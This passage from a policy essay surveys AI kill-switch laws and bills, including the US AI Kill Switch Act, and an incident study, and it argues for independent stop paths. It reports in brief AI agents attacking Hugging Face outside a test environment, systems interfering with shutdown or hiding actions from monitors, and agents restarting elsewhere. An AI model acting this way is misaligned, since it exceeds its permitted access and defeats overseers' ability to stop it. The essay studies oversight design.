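Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. State agencies can also require a suspension when necessary. Perez considers this the national law that most completely assigns responsibility for stopping a system. Neither country's provisions mention a second mechanism, regular tests or copies of the system.

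### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal of 2026 is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress. It would cover companies that offer others an AI system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from that system. The insurer would probably not be covered, but the developer of its model might be.

Covered companies would have to maintain "a technical capability" to do four things:

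- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The second and third actions would leave the company's own agents running. All four could also depend on one console and one login, because the bill doesn't require them to be independent.

It also does not require regular tests. The Department of Homeland Security would use audits, telemetry or inspections to check that a stop had worked, but only after ordering one. A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. But a company that never tests its stop mechanism may never discover the defect, so the 30 days may never begin.

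The department could order a stop once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, and an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed the order. The confirmation and the audit are the bill's best features for a shutdown path because they provide the return channel that the EU law lacks.

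A government order of this kind would add a second party with authority but not a second path to the machines, because the order would go to the company, which would carry it out with its own equipment. The bill's penalty of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order could overcome a company's reluctance, but a company whose only console had failed would still be unable to carry out the order.

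The definition of an incident has another gap, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The sponsors presumably want to cover such cases. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu cited unauthorised hacks by AI models as the reason to pass the bill this year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

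Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23. It went to the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and had not become law when Perez published the survey in October.

The table applies the same four questions to this bill and to the three laws that can stop a running system.

| Rule | Mechanisms | Independence | Testing of the stop | Every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | One button or similar procedure | Not required | Documentation before sale, no drills | Not specified |
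| Korea, Article 60 | Emergency shutdown, recommended to companies | Not required | Not specified | Not specified |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Suspension or recall, by any means | Not required | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Four actions, which can share one control | Not required | Audit after an order | Not specified |

S.B. 1047, an older Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, came closer to the design rule. It would have required a "full shutdown" to cover the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. In some circumstances it would also have required the operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's model. Together, these duties would have given some systems two stop points with different owners. But the bill did not require separate routes to those stop points, and it did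 not cover copies outside the developer's control.

### Other proposals and company rules

Other American proposals have not changed the position. In September 2026, the Senate blocked Senator John Kennedy's request for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A single objection defeats such a request, so the result is weak evidence of how a vote would go. Feldgoise and colleagues' list of proposals to require kill switches includes Senate bill 5417 and an executive order that California's governor issued on September 18 to advance the creation of one. Perez, writing after that order, found no American AI law or order that grants the power to halt a running system.

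The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. In May, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency, according to Computer Weekly. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, a power over data centres would add a stop point that the model's developer doesn't own.

Company frameworks mostly concern decisions made before a model is in use. Perez finds that the published frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding development or release, but not for halting a model already running. OpenAI's procedure of pausing an activity after 30 minutes of doubt is therefore stricter than its framework, but it is the company's own practice, which it can change.

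Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 requires developers to describe how they would withdraw a new version or turn features off, and how long each would take to reach all endpoints. Of the forty instruments, it perhaps comes closest to the every-copy check, though it requires a description rather than a working mechanism.

In September 2026 Microsoft also published a draft code of conduct for its models. THE Journal reported that the draft requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Successful training would remove one reason for a stop to fail, but it would not add a second path, because an order would still have to reach the program that runs the model.

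### What was missing in 1,213 incidents

Perez's incident study found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents, which shows how far practice is from a two-path rule. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Two language models from rival companies, Claude and Codex, coded them without access to each other's answers. Perez left out 187 of the original 1,400 incidents because AI was incidental to the harm.

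Most of the 241 stops came from institutions. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered stops in 58, courts ordered them in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut systems off in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in the other 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an available one. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, and the table shows whether it was the authority to compel or carry out a stop or the technology to do it.

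| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

For agentic systems, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. But the sample includes few agents like the insurer's. Fifteen of the 30 cases involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents.

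The totals depend heavily on one coding rule. Perez treated harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a gap in legal authority, because the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases of missing authority. Someone who thought the main problem was the lack of reliable screening technology would classify many of those cases differently. The finding about physical harm depends less on this rule, but it is based on far fewer cases.

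The coding was also uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop had been feasible in about 60%. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. The database omits unreported incidents and is less likely to include cases where a stop quietly prevented harm. These results therefore describe only reported incidents and can't be used to estimate how often stopping fails in general.

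### First paths before second ones

A simple calculation partly supports the view that these results make a rule about second paths premature. Suppose each path fails with probability p when needed. Adding a path to a system with none prevents a failed stop with probability 1 − p. Adding a second, independent path to a system with one prevents a failed stop only if the first fails and the second works, which has probability p(1 − p). The first path is therefore 1/p times as valuable.

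If each path independently fails 10% of the time, a first path prevents 90 failed stops in 100 emergencies, and a second prevents nine more. A regulator that could pay for only one new path should normally give it to a system without one, assuming equal costs and equal danger. A second path would be better if emergencies in the system that already had one were more than ten times as harmful. That threshold would be higher if the same cause could disable both paths.

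The study can't show how often a second path would have helped, because it has no category for stops that were tried but failed, which is where a spare mechanism matters most. It sorts incidents by whether a stop was used, available but unused, missing, or impossible in principle (no incidents fell into the last group). In the 340 cases where nobody used an available stop, a second person with authority might have acted, but a second button would probably have gone unused too.

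Systems with no shutdown path would also fail a two-path rule. The practical difficulty is that a company has to identify its first path before it can judge whether a second is separate from it.

### A working stop at each site

Perez's main proposal starts with the first way to stop an agent. Somebody could stop an agent at six or more sites: the model, the agent's connections to tools and services, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. No law in force covers the servers a deployment runs on, the processors, or the power supply. Perez would require whoever controls a site to keep a working way to stop the agent there and to use it when ordered.

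Before deployment, the companies involved would need a stop plan that binds everyone who must cooperate in a stop. Public authorities would gain an emergency power over infrastructure, including computing providers and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. The parts that check and carry out a stop order would have to work independently of the agent. Perez also wants the supervising authority to be able to act without relying on the AI systems it may order stopped, which would avoid the problem Facebook had when its repair tools ran on the broken network.

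Some of the six sites have to act together to stop an agent, so a stop at each one doesn't provide six separate ways to stop it. Perez points out, for example, that an agent's program can restart elsewhere after its server shuts down. If a full halt required both stopping the program and blocking its tools, the proposed duty would ensure at least one way to do each, while the design rule would require two routes to each.

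The duty also allows the stops at different sites to share a cause of failure. Adding the check for shared causes to the stop plan would fix this, and the check fits there because the plan already has to name every party involved. The AI Kill Switch Act would direct the government to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, and those standards could cover independence and drills without a change to the bill.

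For agents that control physical equipment, Perez proposes a marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password. This would usually provide a way to stop the agent that is separate from the network, but it would work only for hazards that someone there can interrupt.

### The case against mandated kill switches

About six in ten American adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, according to a poll cited in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* by Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026). This concern gives lawmakers a reason to act quickly, but Klaassen and Frazier object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

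The AI Kill Switch Act is clearer than the others about who would order a stop. The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate and could be as narrow as one account, but the bill lets the Secretary choose what to shut off. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader stops may cause more collateral damage.

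The objection is strongest against the bill's criteria for when a stop is justified. Under the bill, a loss-of-control scenario includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could cover an agent that misunderstands an instruction and books the wrong flight. The proportionality requirement would probably prevent a shutdown over such a mistake, but it also leaves much to one official's judgement.

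A mistaken order could last a week or more, because it would stay in force while the company sought reconsideration. The company would have 48 hours to ask, and the department would have five days to decide. If the department did nothing, the request would fail. A court might take longer. Perez would limit this risk by requiring each order to give reasons, state the conditions for resuming and expire after a short period unless officials showed that it was still necessary.

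The best reply to the objection is that governments can already stop AI systems without a law written for the purpose. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 relied on export controls, and the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic disputed the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. Leaving kill switches out of the law would not have prevented the withdrawal, and a statute could have specified what evidence the government needed and how to appeal.

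Perez's own figures raise another objection. If authority is usually what is missing, a law that requires more switches addresses the smaller problem. This is a fair criticism of a mandate covering every kind of AI, but it applies less to agents and physical systems, where the technology was usually missing and a second path would matter most.
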